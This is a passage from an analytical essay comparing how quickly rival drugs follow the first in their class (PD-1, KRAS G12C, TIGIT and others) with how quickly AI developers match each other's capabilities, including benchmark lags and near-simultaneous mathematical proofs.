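**More companies.** In the simple model, going from two companies to five shortens the expected gap by only about a year. Cockburn's *Blurred Boundaries* cites industry figures showing that a record number of new candidates, more than 3,200, entered development from 2001 to 2003. That is too late to explain the short gaps of the late 1990s, because those drugs mostly entered development around 1990 or earlier. A proper test would need the number of companies working on each target at that time, including those that failed. Even a clear increase might be a result of the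 move to known targets rather than a separate cause.

The 1984 generics law made it easier for generics to enter, which reduced the value of a follow-on drug that arrived late. The timing is consistent with the law shrinking the gap, since the median fell from 7.2 years for classes that opened in 1980–84 to 4.1 years for those that opened in 1985–89. But the law could not have led companies to start those rival drugs much earlier, because many were already in development when it passed. Its quickest effect would have been to discourage slow rivals, which removes long gaps from the data without making any company faster.

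This can't be the whole explanation, because the number of fast rivals also rose. On the Tufts list, only one class from the entire 1970s gained a second drug within two years, compared with twelve from the four years 1995–98. Discouraging slow rivals could not have produced that increase. The law may still have encouraged companies to hurry, but no one appears to have measured how much.

If insurers refuse to pay much for another similar drug, a company has a reason to arrive before the market fills up, but also a reason to stay away or to take longer and make a better drug. Managers told DiMasi and Paquette that cost pressure was making companies care less about being first, and Lanthier and colleagues suggest that reluctant insurers contributed to the slowdown after the 1990s. Because cost pressure could either shorten or lengthen the gap between rivals, it needs to be tested before it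 can explain either change, and it hasn't been.

**Larger markets.** A bigger market has room for more companies and gives them more reason to enter quickly. Agarwal and Gort found support for this across industries. The evidence from drugs is indirect but consistent with it, since drugs for rare disorders attract fewer follow-ons and best-selling classes attract new entrants quickly. Market size could also help explain why the gap grew again after 1998, when, according to Lanthier and colleagues, companies had turned towards rare diseases. Testing the effect of market size would require comparing the sales expected for each new class when rivals were deciding whether to enter, because actual sales depend partly on how many rivals entered.

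## What individual drug classes show: fast seconds, slow seconds and shared failure

Medians and spending data rarely show why a company started work on a target or what it knew at the time. The histories of particular drugs sometimes do. These four pairs include two of the shortest gaps of recent years and two very long ones:

| First drug | Second drug | Main use | US approvals | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
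| Pembrolizumab (Merck) | Nivolumab (Bristol Myers Squibb) | Several cancers | September and December 2014 | Under 4 months |
| Sotorasib (Amgen) | Adagrasib (Mirati) | Lung cancer | May 2021 and December 2022 | 18 months |
| Gabapentin (Parke-Davis) | Pregabalin (Pfizer) | Epilepsy, nerve pain | December 1993 and December 2004 | 11 years |
| Allopurinol (Burroughs Wellcome) | Febuxostat (Takeda) | Gout | 1966 and 2009 | 42 years |

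### PD-1: the late starter finished first

PD-1 is a protein on T cells, the immune cells that kill infected and cancerous cells. When activated, it suppresses the T cells, and many tumors protect themselves by activating it. An antibody that blocks PD-1 prevents this suppression. Tasuku Honjo's group in Japan first described the protein in 1992, and experiments in mice later suggested that blocking it could help against tumors.

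The American company Medarex began the first human trial of a PD-1 antibody, now called nivolumab, in October 2006. According to *Current Strategy to Treat Immunogenic Gastrointestinal Cancers*, the trial ran until June 2009 and enrolled 39 patients with five kinds of advanced cancer. Three responded, including a man with colorectal cancer whose tumors disappeared. A trial with almost 300 patients did not repeat that success in colorectal cancer. Bristol Myers Squibb, Medarex's partner since 2004, bought the company in 2009.

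Pembrolizumab came from Organon, a Dutch company that had found its own PD-1 antibody and was adapting it for use in people by 2006. Nobody had yet shown that blocking PD-1 helped patients, so the two companies were in a race. Organon then changed owners twice and became part of Merck, which had little interest in cancer immunotherapy. In early 2010 Merck stopped work on the antibody and prepared to license it out.

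Merck reversed that decision within the year. In June 2010 researchers reported that ipilimumab, a Bristol Myers Squibb drug that releases a different brake, CTLA-4, had helped people with advanced melanoma live longer. The results of the 39-patient PD-1 trial also came out that year. Merck filed its IND by the end of 2010 and treated its first patients in 2011. Roy Baynes, formerly Merck's chief medical officer, told the trade publication PharmaVoice in 2024 that a growing awareness that PD-1 would be important had "re-energized" the company. His account is second-hand, because he joined Merck only after seeing trial data at a conference in 2013, but the order of events in 2010 supports it.

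Merck was about five years behind and caught up by expanding its first trial, initially a test of doses, into a much larger study. Whenever patients with one type of cancer responded well, Merck added more patients with that cancer, and the trial eventually treated over 1,200 people, according to *Cancer immunotherapy trials*. The FDA approved pembrolizumab on 4 September 2014 based on results from 173 melanoma patients in that trial. Tumors shrank in 26% of them, according to *Development of PD-1 and PD-L1 inhibitors as a form of cancer immunotherapy*. Pembrolizumab took about three and a half years to get from first patient to approval, compared with eight for nivolumab.

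By the Tufts method this is a clear race, because nivolumab had been in human trials for eight years when the FDA approved pembrolizumab. The method would not show that Merck decided to compete after seeing a rival's results in patients. Merck was also first to win American approval, so anyone looking for imitators among the follow-on drugs would examine the wrong company. The order was different in Japan, which approved nivolumab in July 2014, two months before the first American approval.

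Merck's response was also unusual. Cunningham and colleagues found that a success with a different mechanism normally deters companies in the same therapeutic group, but ipilimumab's success encouraged Merck. This may be because it and Merck's own drug both release a brake on T cells, so success with one made the other more credible.

### KRAS G12C: a target without a handle

KRAS is a protein that helps control when cells grow. Researchers have known since the early 1980s that mutant forms of it drive many cancers, so companies had good reason to want a drug that targets it decades before they had one. But most drugs work by fitting into a pocket on a protein, and KRAS seemed to have none. A scientist quoted in a sponsored feature in Scientific American compared its surface to a billiard ball.

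In November 2013 Kevan Shokat's group at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) published a way to inhibit G12C, a common mutant of KRAS that has the amino acid cysteine where the normal protein has glycine. Cysteine easily forms strong chemical bonds. The group found molecules that attach to it, sit in a previously unknown pocket nearby and hold the protein in its inactive state. The molecules do not affect the normal protein in healthy cells (UCSF, 2013).

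A few people knew about the pocket before the paper was published. Shokat had co-founded a company, Araxes, to develop the discovery, and it signed an exclusive deal with Janssen, part of Johnson & Johnson, in February 2013, according to the science and business newsletter SciBX (2014). That gave the two companies a start of about nine months on anyone who learned of the pocket from the paper, but neither of the first two approved drugs was theirs.

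Mirati, a small American company, started its KRAS program in 2014, according to WuXi AppTec's *The Journey to “Druggable”*, a first-person account by the only chemist on Mirati's discovery team in 2015. *Treatment Strategies for KRAS-Mutated Non-Small-Cell Lung Cancer* reports that Amgen's sotorasib entered human trials in August 2018, so Mirati began about four years before anyone had taken its rival's drug. Its own drug, adagrasib, entered human trials in January 2019, before Amgen had presented any results in patients.

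This is the best example here of two companies developing drugs in parallel without one copying the other's success. *MYC and KRAS cooperation*, a scientific review, traces both drugs to the 2013 discovery, and the timing of Mirati's program is consistent with that. The laboratory result triggered both programs by removing a technical obstacle to a target that drug companies already wanted to pursue.

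The approval gap exaggerates how far Mirati was behind Amgen. Amgen's sotorasib and Mirati's adagrasib entered trials five months apart, but the FDA approved sotorasib on 28 May 2021 and adagrasib in December 2022. BioWorld (2022) described Amgen's head start as a year and a half.

Sotorasib went from first human trial to approval in only two years and nine months. Both it and pembrolizumab took less than McNamee and colleagues' four-year minimum. For today's fastest cancer drugs, a second approval within four years of the first is therefore weaker evidence that the rival was already in trials when the first drug was approved than it was in the 1990s, when the FDA rarely approved drugs on such early data.

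### Gabapentin and allopurinol: decades without a rival

Manfouo and Seifert (2025), in *New drugs and their performance 10 years after approval*, followed 190 drugs that reached the German market between 2004 and 2011, excluding antibodies and one group of cancer drugs. Four of the ten most prescribed were the second drug in their class. Two of these arrived one year and four years after the first drug, pregabalin arrived nine years after, and febuxostat nearly 50 years after. These figures are approximate, and American approval dates give 11 years for pregabalin and 42 for febuxostat. Manfouo and Seifert do not explain the delays.

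Pregabalin was slow to follow gabapentin, and the same company owned both drugs. Parke-Davis, which sold gabapentin, licensed pregabalin from Northwestern University, where chemists had made it by 1989. Pfizer acquired both drugs when it bought Parke-Davis's parent company in 2000. A workable molecule existed four years before the FDA approved gabapentin, and gabapentin's large sales proved there was a market, but there was no second company to develop pregabalin. The owner of both drugs presumably felt less urgency to launch a competitor to its own product than an outsider would have.

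Outsiders also didn't know gabapentin's target, the protein it acts on. Chemists had designed the drug to imitate GABA, a substance that calms nerve cells, but it turned out to work in some other way. Parke-Davis researchers didn't report until 1996 that it binds to part of a channel that lets calcium into nerve cells. Before then, a rival could have made variations on gabapentin's structure, but it could not have screened thousands of unrelated molecules against the right protein. This fits the idea that rivals start closer together when the target is known, although one case can't establish it.

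Allopurinol treats gout by blocking xanthine oxidase, the enzyme that makes uric acid, which forms painful crystals in the joints. By the late 1960s, companies had a known enzyme, human evidence that blocking it worked, and a common disease to treat, so ignorance of the target can't explain the wait for febuxostat. There also turned out to be demand for a second drug. Manfouo and Seifert report that febuxostat cost more than five times as much as existing treatment in Germany, yet it became one of the ten most prescribed drugs in their study.

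A shortage of good molecules may have contributed. Febuxostat, from the Japanese company Teijin, has a quite different structure from allopurinol, and chemists may have needed better tools to find it. Lack of interest is the more likely explanation, though approval dates can't confirm it. Allopurinol worked for most patients and had become a cheap generic, so a new drug would have had to be clearly better to justify its price. The FDA added only about four of the 42 years, by asking for more evidence on febuxostat's heart risks.

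Both second drugs arrived too late to be included in DiMasi and Paquette's 2004 list. Adding allopurinol's 42-year gap to the nine classes from the 1960s would raise their mean from 7.2 years to about 10.7. The median would change much less, which is a good reason to prefer it.

### TIGIT: how a crowd formed around a false lead

After the success of the PD-1 drugs, companies looked for other proteins that restrain the immune system. TIGIT, which is also found on T cells, was one of the most attractive. In 2014 researchers at Genentech, part of the Swiss company Roche, reported mouse experiments suggesting that blocking TIGIT could strengthen the immune attack on tumors. The first trials in people began in 2016.

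In 2020 Roche presented a phase II trial of its TIGIT antibody, tiragolumab, in 135 people with advanced lung cancer. All received a drug that blocks PD-L1, the protein that tumors use to activate the PD-1 brake, and half also received tiragolumab. Tumors shrank in 31% of the patients on both drugs and 16% of those on the PD-L1 drug alone, a difference of about ten patients. If tiragolumab did nothing, a difference this large would arise by chance about 4 or 5% of the time.

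Large companies soon bought into the field. In June 2021 the British company GSK agreed to pay $625 million upfront for a share in a TIGIT drug from the Belgian company iTeos. That December Novartis paid $300 million for an option on another from BeiGene, a company founded in Beijing. Roche and Merck were eventually each running about a dozen phase II and III trials.

A result like Roche's justifies less confidence if the drug was unlikely to work in the first place. Suppose the trial had an 80% chance of looking good if the drug worked and a 5% chance if it didn't. A drug that started with a 20% chance of working would have an 80% chance after a good result. A drug that started with a 5% chance, roughly the success rate of cancer drugs as a whole, would have only a 46% chance. Companies probably gave TIGIT drugs much better odds than average because PD-1 drugs had worked, and that analogy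 may have misled them more than the trial did.

The larger trials mostly failed. Roche reported the first failure, in small-cell lung cancer, in May 2022, and its main lung cancer trial soon missed its first goal too. In another trial, patients on tiragolumab did worse than the comparison group. One trial in esophageal cancer succeeded, but it compared two antibodies plus chemotherapy with chemotherapy alone, so it could not show what tiragolumab added. Novartis gave up its option in 2023, and GSK and BeiGene ended their programs in 2025.

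Zhang, Osipenko and Hickman (2026), in *Human and financial consequences of herding in oncology drug development*, used two public registries to count everything that companies had tried:

| TIGIT drugs for cancer | Count |
|---|---|
| Companies | 21 |
| Drugs | 30 |
| Clinical trials, May 2016 to September 2025 | 220 |
| Patients enrolled | nearly 49,000 |
| Estimated cost of the trials | $3.1 billion to $3.6 billion |
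| Drugs terminated by November 2025 | 8 |
| Drugs approved by November 2025 | 0 |

Nearly 15,000 of the patients were in trials of the eight terminated drugs. The totals include people in comparison groups, many of whom received standard treatment, so fewer than 49,000 people took a TIGIT drug. The estimated cost is roughly $63,000 to $73,000 per patient.

There were few terminations given how many trials had failed by then, but this fits Krieger's finding that most companies continue for at least six months after a rival's failure. Some companies also had a reason to think their own drug was different. TIGIT antibodies can attract other immune cells that kill whatever the antibody is attached to, which might include the T cells the treatment depends on. So Arcus and its partner Gilead tested a version that did not do this, but it failed as well. AstraZeneca is continuing with eleven phase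 III trials of a drug that blocks both TIGIT and PD-1. If that drug succeeds, researchers will have to work out how much of the benefit comes from blocking TIGIT.

Zhang and colleagues call this herding, which they define as five or more companies competing to develop drugs for the same target. Their definition doesn't require that the companies influenced each other, but the history suggests that they did, at least in part. GSK and Novartis made their payments after Roche's result, when developing their own drugs would have taken years. However, companies had been running TIGIT trials for four years before that result, and some had separate reasons for interest. Merck, for example, needed a successor to pembrolizumab, whose original patents expire in 2028, according to the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ). The registry totals don't show how many of the 21 companies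 would have entered without Roche's result.

TIGIT will not appear in any study of approval gaps unless the FDA approves two of these drugs. Other targets on which every company fails won't appear either. Suppose ten promising targets each attract ten companies, and only three targets turn out to be right. A researcher looking back at approvals will find three classes, probably with short gaps, but will not see the 70 companies that pursued the other seven targets.

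Approval gaps therefore can't show how often a promising target is a false lead, which is 1 − *p* in the formula for shared failure. Estimating that would require listing the targets companies were pursuing at some past date and checking which ones later produced a drug. A list made today would be biased, because people remember the targets that worked and the most expensive failures.

### How crowded the field is now

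TIGIT is not even among the most crowded targets. L.E.K. Consulting's *Is Biopharma Doing Enough to Advance Novel Targets?* uses a commercial database from Citeline to count the drugs in laboratory or human testing at the end of 2024. About 10,000 of them had a known target. Since some drugs act on several targets, these made up about 13,600 pairs of a drug and a target. Just 37 targets, or 2% of the total, accounted for about a quarter of the pairs, with at least 50 drugs each. The consultancy's counts include:

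| Target | Drugs in development |
|---|---|
| GLP-1 receptor (diabetes and obesity) | 208 |
| PD-1 | 194 |
| PD-L1 | 191 |
| KRAS | 156 |
| Tau (Alzheimer's disease) | 54 |
| TIGIT | 50 |

The first four already had approved drugs, and much of the crowding is on such targets, where a company can be confident that the biology is right. Tau and TIGIT had no approved drugs, so the more than one hundred drugs aimed at them depended on unproven ideas. But 83% of targets had fewer than ten drugs.

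L.E.K. Consulting also found that the number of new targets entering development each year fell from about 100 a decade ago to about 30 in 2024, although the total number of drugs in development almost doubled. L.E.K. sells advice to drug companies on questions like this. The fall may be partly an artifact, because the database lists no specific target for about half of all drugs in development, and companies may reveal the targets of their newest drugs only later. The count also describes a single date, so it can't show whether companies crowd together more than they did in the 1990s.

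Companies kept launching drugs that block the PD-1 pathway long after the first ones succeeded. By September 2024, seven more had followed pembrolizumab and nivolumab onto the market, according to PharmaVoice. Jedd Wolchok, an oncologist who ran some of the early trials, told the publication that patients did not need so many and that the money could have gone into finding another important checkpoint. In 2021, two senior FDA officials had complained of a "Wild West of drug development", with too many companies running redundant trials, according to ICIJ. But the search for another checkpoint led to TIGIT, so spreading the money more widely would not have guaranteed a better result.

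Chinese companies have joined both of the fast classes. China approved its first domestic PD-1 antibody, Junshi's toripalimab, in December 2018, a little over four years after the United States approved pembrolizumab. China had approved its first foreign PD-1 antibody, nivolumab, six months earlier. It approved its first domestic KRAS G12C drug, fulzerasib, from Innovent and GenFleet, in August 2024, just over three years after the United States approved sotorasib.

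The KRAS discovery has an exact publication date, which allows a more direct comparison. Amgen's drug was first approved about seven and a half years after Shokat's paper, Mirati's after about nine, and Innovent and GenFleet's after a little under eleven. The first Chinese drug was less than two years behind the second American one. The approvals came from two different regulators, and the comparison covers only companies that succeeded. It also doesn't show when the Chinese laboratories began work, which could have been soon after the paper or only once Amgen had results in patients.

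### Why most later drugs are slow even when second drugs are fast

Only 28 of the 189 later entrants (15%) in L.E.K. Consulting's *When Is It Too Late?* came within two years of the first drug in their class, even though so many companies work on the same targets.

Companies have a strong incentive to be among the 28. Those drugs averaged about $1.1 billion in American sales in their fifth year, compared with about $380 million for the slower ones, though some of the figures are forecasts. Part of the difference is probably due to the markets rather than the timing, since the most lucrative classes attract the fastest rivals. Late drugs can still do well if they are better. Of the 189, 22 sold more than expected from their order of arrival, and most of those were clearly more effective or safer than the first drug.

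The 15% is compatible with short approval gaps because it counts every later drug, not only the second. In the PD-1 class, nivolumab arrived less than four months after the first drug, Roche's atezolizumab took 20 months, and every other later drug took more than two years. By PharmaVoice's count, two of eight drugs were fast, in a class with one of the shortest approval gaps on record.

Suppose each class has 3.3 later entrants, the average on the 2004 Tufts list. If the second drug in every class arrived within two years and all subsequent drugs took longer, only about 30% of later entrants would be fast. A 15% share would then mean that about half of second drugs arrived within two years. This estimate is rough because L.E.K. defines classes differently and some third drugs are fast too, but it implies a median gap of about two years, not far from DiMasi and Chakravarthy's 2.7 years.

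## What the record shows about gaps between AI developers

The Tufts researchers asked how long the second drug in each class took to arrive, and how far along its maker was in developing it when the first was approved. Both questions also apply to AI, where the equivalent of the approval gap is the capability gap, the time between when one developer first demonstrates an ability and when a rival demonstrates a comparable one.

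However, no regulator records when AI models gain new abilities, and researchers disagree about when two models are comparable. Recent estimates of the gap between developers range from a few hours to most of a year, depending on the measure.

### How far open-weight models trail

The most regular measurements compare open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so anyone can run them, with closed models, which are available only through the developer's own service. The best open-weight models now come from Chinese companies.

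Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch estimates both how hard each test is and how capable each model is, so it can compare models that were given different tests. The lag between open-weight and closed models is the time since a closed model first reached the score an open-weight model has now reached. *How far behind is open-source AI?* applies a similar rule to the Intelligence Index, an average of several tests published by the company Artificial Analysis (2026).

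*How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, instead tracks 17 benchmarks. Each of its roughly 110 data points is the time an open-weight model took to match a score that a closed model had already reached. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also gives a figure for hacking.

| Comparison | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index, October 2025 | 3 months |
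| Epoch Capabilities Index, since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Intelligence Index, the model GLM-5.2 in June 2026 | 3.4 months |
| Nine public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| Eight private benchmarks | 8–10 months |
| Hacking ability, October 2026 | 6–7 months |

The most worrying difference is between public and private benchmarks. Developers can train on public test questions, by accident or on purpose, and tune their models to do well on famous tests. If open-weight developers do this more than the leaders, public tests understate how far behind they are. The private tests may also happen to cover skills in which open-weight models are weaker.

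The lag on Epoch's index rose by a month between the two measurements, which *The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, 2026) describes as a slight widening. The gap in points grew from about 7 to about 8, and Epoch AI compares the 8-point gap to the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. A change this small is weak evidence of a trend.

These lags also can be measured only after an open-weight model matches a given score. In June 2026 GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Intelligence Index, a score GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. But Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was already at 60, and nobody could know how long an open-weight model would take to get there. The average leaves out scores that no open-weight model has reached, so it misses the slowest cases, much as truncation removes slow follow-on drugs.

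The second developer to reach a given level of capability is usually another company with closed models. An open-weight model, like a late drug in a crowded class, can be the fourth or fifth to reach it.

### How long a leader stays first

The leading companies are much closer to each other. When Artificial Analysis introduced version 4.0 of its index in January 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 50, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 49 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 48, according to The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked in a three-way tie*. The companies released the three models within a month of each other in late 2025. That version of the index gave equal weight to agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps), programming, scientific reasoning and general ability.

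First place has changed hands several times since. Google took it in February with Gemini 3.1 Pro. By June Anthropic was ahead with Claude Fable 5, and in August Artificial Analysis ranked Claude Opus 5 first with a score of 63. Google regained the lead on 28 October with Gemini 4 Carbon, which was at first available only to selected users. By 18 November Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra held the top two places, so Google's lead apparently lasted three weeks or less.

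Building and testing a new flagship model normally takes longer than three weeks, so Anthropic and OpenAI were almost certainly working on their models before Google's appeared. That makes this parallel work by the Tufts standard. They could still have brought a release forward or added some late training in response to Google's model.

An overall score hides how widely the gap between AI developers varies by task. *Gemini Takes the Lead* reports that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, when it led the index, scored 40% on GDPval-AA, a test of professional work. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 57%, and even the open-weight GLM-5 scored 45%. On a set of visual logic puzzles, however, Gemini beat Anthropic's best model 77% to 69%.

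### Who was already at work

AI companies rarely publish anything like the trial and patent dates that the Tufts researchers used, but some individual cases have left a partial record:

| Ability | First developer | Later developer | Gap | Best reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long reasoning | OpenAI, September 2024 | DeepSeek, January 2025 | 4 months | Unknown |
| Hacking at the level of Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic, April 2026 | No clear date | Unknown | Unknown |
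| Breakthroughs on fluid equations | Buckmaster and Alpöge, 15 August 2026 | OpenAI, 5 September 2026 | 3 weeks, on related problems | Response to a rumor |
| Refuting the Exponential Time Hypothesis | OpenAI, 26 October 2026 | Anthropic, the same night in California | Within a day | Parallel work |
| Separating VP from VNP | Anthropic, 23 November 2026 | OpenAI, the same day | Under 4 hours | Parallel work, probably |

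The dates for the fluid equations are when each team found its result. The others are when the developer made its work public.

### Models that reason at length

OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024. It had trained the model to work through a long series of steps before answering, which greatly improved its results in mathematics and programming. The Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model trained to do the same, on 20 January 2025.

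DeepSeek put a preview of its R1 reasoning model online on 20 November 2024, ten weeks after OpenAI released o1-preview, and reported similar scores on mathematics tests. The gap is usually given as four months, which is the time until the full release of R1 in January 2025. Alibaba and Google also released experimental reasoning models before the end of 2024.

The gap is much longer by a stricter standard. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* uses WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems that a model must solve by writing code. R1 did not match OpenAI's reasoning models on them. Eleven months after o1-preview's release, DeepSeek had released an improved R1 and several other Chinese models had roughly caught up with DeepSeek, but none had matched o1.

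The gap looks different again when measured by practical use. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, but that the newer open-weight models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding jobs that closed models do. The claim about R1 is surely too sweeping, but a model can match a rival's test scores long before customers treat it as a substitute.

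DeepSeek had some of the groundwork in place before OpenAI demonstrated o1. In February 2024 it published a paper describing the reinforcement learning method it later used to train R1. (Reinforcement learning rewards a model for good answers.) DeepSeek's position resembled that of a drug company that has patented a molecule but may not have decided to develop it. The paper doesn't show when DeepSeek began training a model to reason at length, or whether it would have committed as much computing power without o1's success.

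OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning from users, which made direct copying harder. But it showed publicly that the approach worked and that longer reasoning gave better answers. A rival with the right method could have learned from this that the method was worth a large investment. A rival's similar model could therefore have come from parallel work, a response to o1, or some of both.

### Claude Mythos and hacking

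In April 2026 Anthropic gave its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organizations because of a leap in the model's hacking ability. It gave them access so they could secure their software. In a June review of the public evidence, Epoch AI judged that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, but that its advantage in finding them was unclear.

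A rival that kept to the trend would have reached the same level around November 2026. Open-weight models trail in hacking by six to seven months on average, which would put a match in October or November. Both dates are estimates based on averages, and a jump this large might take longer than average to copy.

GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, comes closest to being a follower whose arrival can be dated. On 29 October Epoch AI reported that the model had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published the fixes, but users had not yet received them. This is a serious ability, but a fix shows an attacker where to look, which makes the task easier than attacking software without that hint. The result therefore doesn't establish that GLM 5.3 had caught up with Mythos.

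Another company with closed models may have matched Mythos earlier. This is hard to check because outsiders can't freely run both models on the same targets.

It is also unclear what would count as starting work on this ability. All the leading developers were training models to write code before April, and skill at coding helps with hacking. One of them could have matched Mythos without reacting to Anthropic or trying to build a model that was better at hacking.

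### A response that took four days

The clearest case of one developer reacting to news of another's work began with a rumor and involved the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. One of the Millennium Prize Problems, with a prize of $1 million, asks whether a flow that starts smooth always stays smooth.

The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic spent almost a year on related problems. They used Claude and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, extensively, and had a breakthrough on 15 August 2026. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, presents their account alongside OpenAI's.

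OpenAI said that on 1 September it heard rumors that two Millennium Prize Problems had been solved. It then set a large group of AI agents to work on all the open ones. They resolved the Navier–Stokes problem on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started. Putting the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, took another 17 hours.

OpenAI said that a sudden improvement in its internal model was another reason for the effort. The rumor therefore helped persuade the company to use the model on these problems at that moment, but didn't supply the model's ability. Buckmaster and Alpöge's results were about related problems, so OpenAI may have been responding to a bigger success than they had achieved.

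It remains disputed how much OpenAI's solution owed to the pair's. Buckmaster says OpenAI took a similar approach and sent its first prompt after information about their work had reached the company. He asked whether OpenAI's model had been trained on the pair's Codex sessions or had access to them. OpenAI told him the model did not look up user data, but he says it didn't answer his question about training.

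For most drugs, a short gap is strong evidence that the rival had already started, but it is much weaker evidence in AI mathematics. OpenAI found a solution about four days after hearing a rumor, so a company could start only after hearing of a rival's success and still finish within a week of it.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

In the logic problem 3-SAT, a formula consists of conditions that each involve three true-or-false variables, and the task is to decide whether some assignment of values satisfies every condition. With *n* variables there are 2^*n* possible assignments. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time that grows exponentially with *n*, so a better algorithm could shrink the exponent only by a constant factor.

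OpenAI announced a refutation on 26 October 2026 in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. Anthropic posted its own, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), at 05:12 UTC on 27 October, which was still the evening of the 26th in California. (The title means that the exponent grows more slowly than *n*.)

The two results are easy to compare because both companies' algorithms count the solutions, which is harder than finding out whether one exists, and neither relies on random choices. OpenAI's covers conditions of any fixed length, not only those with three variables. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it amounts to trying every combination unless the input has at least 2^131071 variables or clauses, so it has no practical use. Both companies demonstrated an ability to prove a theorem rather than to solve logic problems faster.

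Anthropic says an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October, without human input, after producing 14 million tokens (short pieces of text). Anthropic's staff then worked with Claude on the presentation. Anthropic published after its rival, but if that date is right, it had its result ten days before the rival's announcement and can't have been responding to it.

It isn't clear from OpenAI's announcement when its model found the refutation. The same release included a proof of another famous conjecture, about how sharply waves can focus, and OpenAI's models had found that proof on 18 October. If the refutation was found around the same time, the two companies made their discoveries about two days apart, but this is only a guess.

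OpenAI had been working on related problems for some time. According to the *OpenAI Math Collection*, by 7 October it had published a faster algorithm for subset sum, another problem for which the best known methods take exponential time. This makes it more plausible that OpenAI reached 3-SAT on its own, although it doesn't show when the company started on that problem.

Anthropic describes OpenAI's work as independent and concurrent. A company that wanted sole credit would have had little reason to write this, but the description also protects Anthropic from the suspicion that it copied. Anthropic knew of OpenAI's result by the time it posted the paper. It is still unknown whether either team had heard about the other's work earlier, and news could have spread through the outside experts OpenAI consulted before its release.

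The evidence for parallel work is therefore good, at least for Anthropic. To rule out the influence of a rumor, each company would have to show when it first gave its model the problem and what its staff knew that day.

### VP and VNP

A month later the two companies solved another old problem within hours of each other. It concerns the determinant and the permanent, two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. The determinant is the sum of all the products that can be made by multiplying one entry from each row and column, with a minus sign on some of the products. The permanent is the same sum without the minus signs.

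Computers can calculate the determinant of a matrix quickly. In 1979 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant conjectured that no fast method exists for calculating the permanent using only addition and multiplication. Here "fast" means the number of operations grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*, the number of rows. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that VP is the class of such calculations that are fast in this sense, and VNP is a larger class that includes the permanent.

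Both companies proved Valiant right. Anthropic showed that calculating the permanent needs at least about

2^(*c* (log *n*)^(4/3))

operations, for some positive constant *c*. OpenAI's result has 5/4 in place of 4/3, as Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, notes. Any fixed power *n*^*k* can be written as 2^(*k* log *n*), where log *n* has an exponent of 1. Because 4/3 and 5/4 are both larger than 1, both bounds eventually exceed every fixed power. Anthropic's bound is stronger, but both are enough to settle the conjecture.

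Anthropic published its proof first, on 23 November in the United States, and OpenAI followed 3 hours and 47 minutes later, according to 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), a Chinese news report. OpenAI is very unlikely to have done all the work in that time. Its proof came with about 440,000 lines of Lean, compared with 73,000 for Anthropic's. For the Navier–Stokes proof, the Lean step alone had taken 17 hours, more than four times the gap between the two releases.

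OpenAI had also published an earlier, weaker result about the permanent and the determinant by 7 October. Like a follow-on drug already in trials, this is direct evidence that the follower was working in the field before the leader succeeded. But the result was public, so Anthropic could have read it.

Accounts differ on how similar the proofs are. Aaronson's first impression was that the techniques look similar, since both papers compress the calculation and then use a classic argument called diagonalization. 张 (2026) reports in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* that the proofs share some ideas but differ at key steps, while 新智元 describes the routes as different. Similar ideas wouldn't prove that one team copied the other, because both companies' models learned from much the same mathematical literature. The two proofs also have different bounds, which makes simple copying less likely.

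The Czech report *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* calls the proofs independent but gives no evidence. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* gives only the order in which they appeared. The publication times rule out that OpenAI was responding to Anthropic's paper, but not that it was responding to a rumor some days earlier. OpenAI had shown in September that a few days could be enough to respond.

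### When the public date is not the real one

Developers often hold results back, and this distorts the gap. If the leader and the follower each wait before publishing, then

measured gap = true gap + (follower's wait) − (leader's wait)

The gap between two developers' publication dates matches the gap between their discoveries only if both waited equally long to publish, and unequal waits can reverse the order. Anthropic waited between 10 and 11 days to publish its result on the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The public record has OpenAI ahead by several hours, but if OpenAI found its refutation on 18 October and waited eight days, Anthropic was ahead by two days.

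Product releases are an even worse guide. *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in early October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers written by a model it had not released. Dating OpenAI's ability from the day customers could use the model would put it too late. Conversely, a company that releases a barely tested preview can appear to lead a rival that may have had something similar for months and held it back.

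A rival's publication can also prompt researchers to publish sooner. Once Anthropic had published its VP–VNP proof, OpenAI had little reason to keep polishing its own. Buckmaster and Alpöge rushed out their papers after learning what OpenAI had done. Researchers can thus time their publication in response to a rival even when they did the work independently, which brings publication dates closer together and makes followers look closer behind than they were.

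Drug companies can't react to a rival's launch this quickly, because they have to finish their trials and wait for FDA approval.

### When the tests stop working

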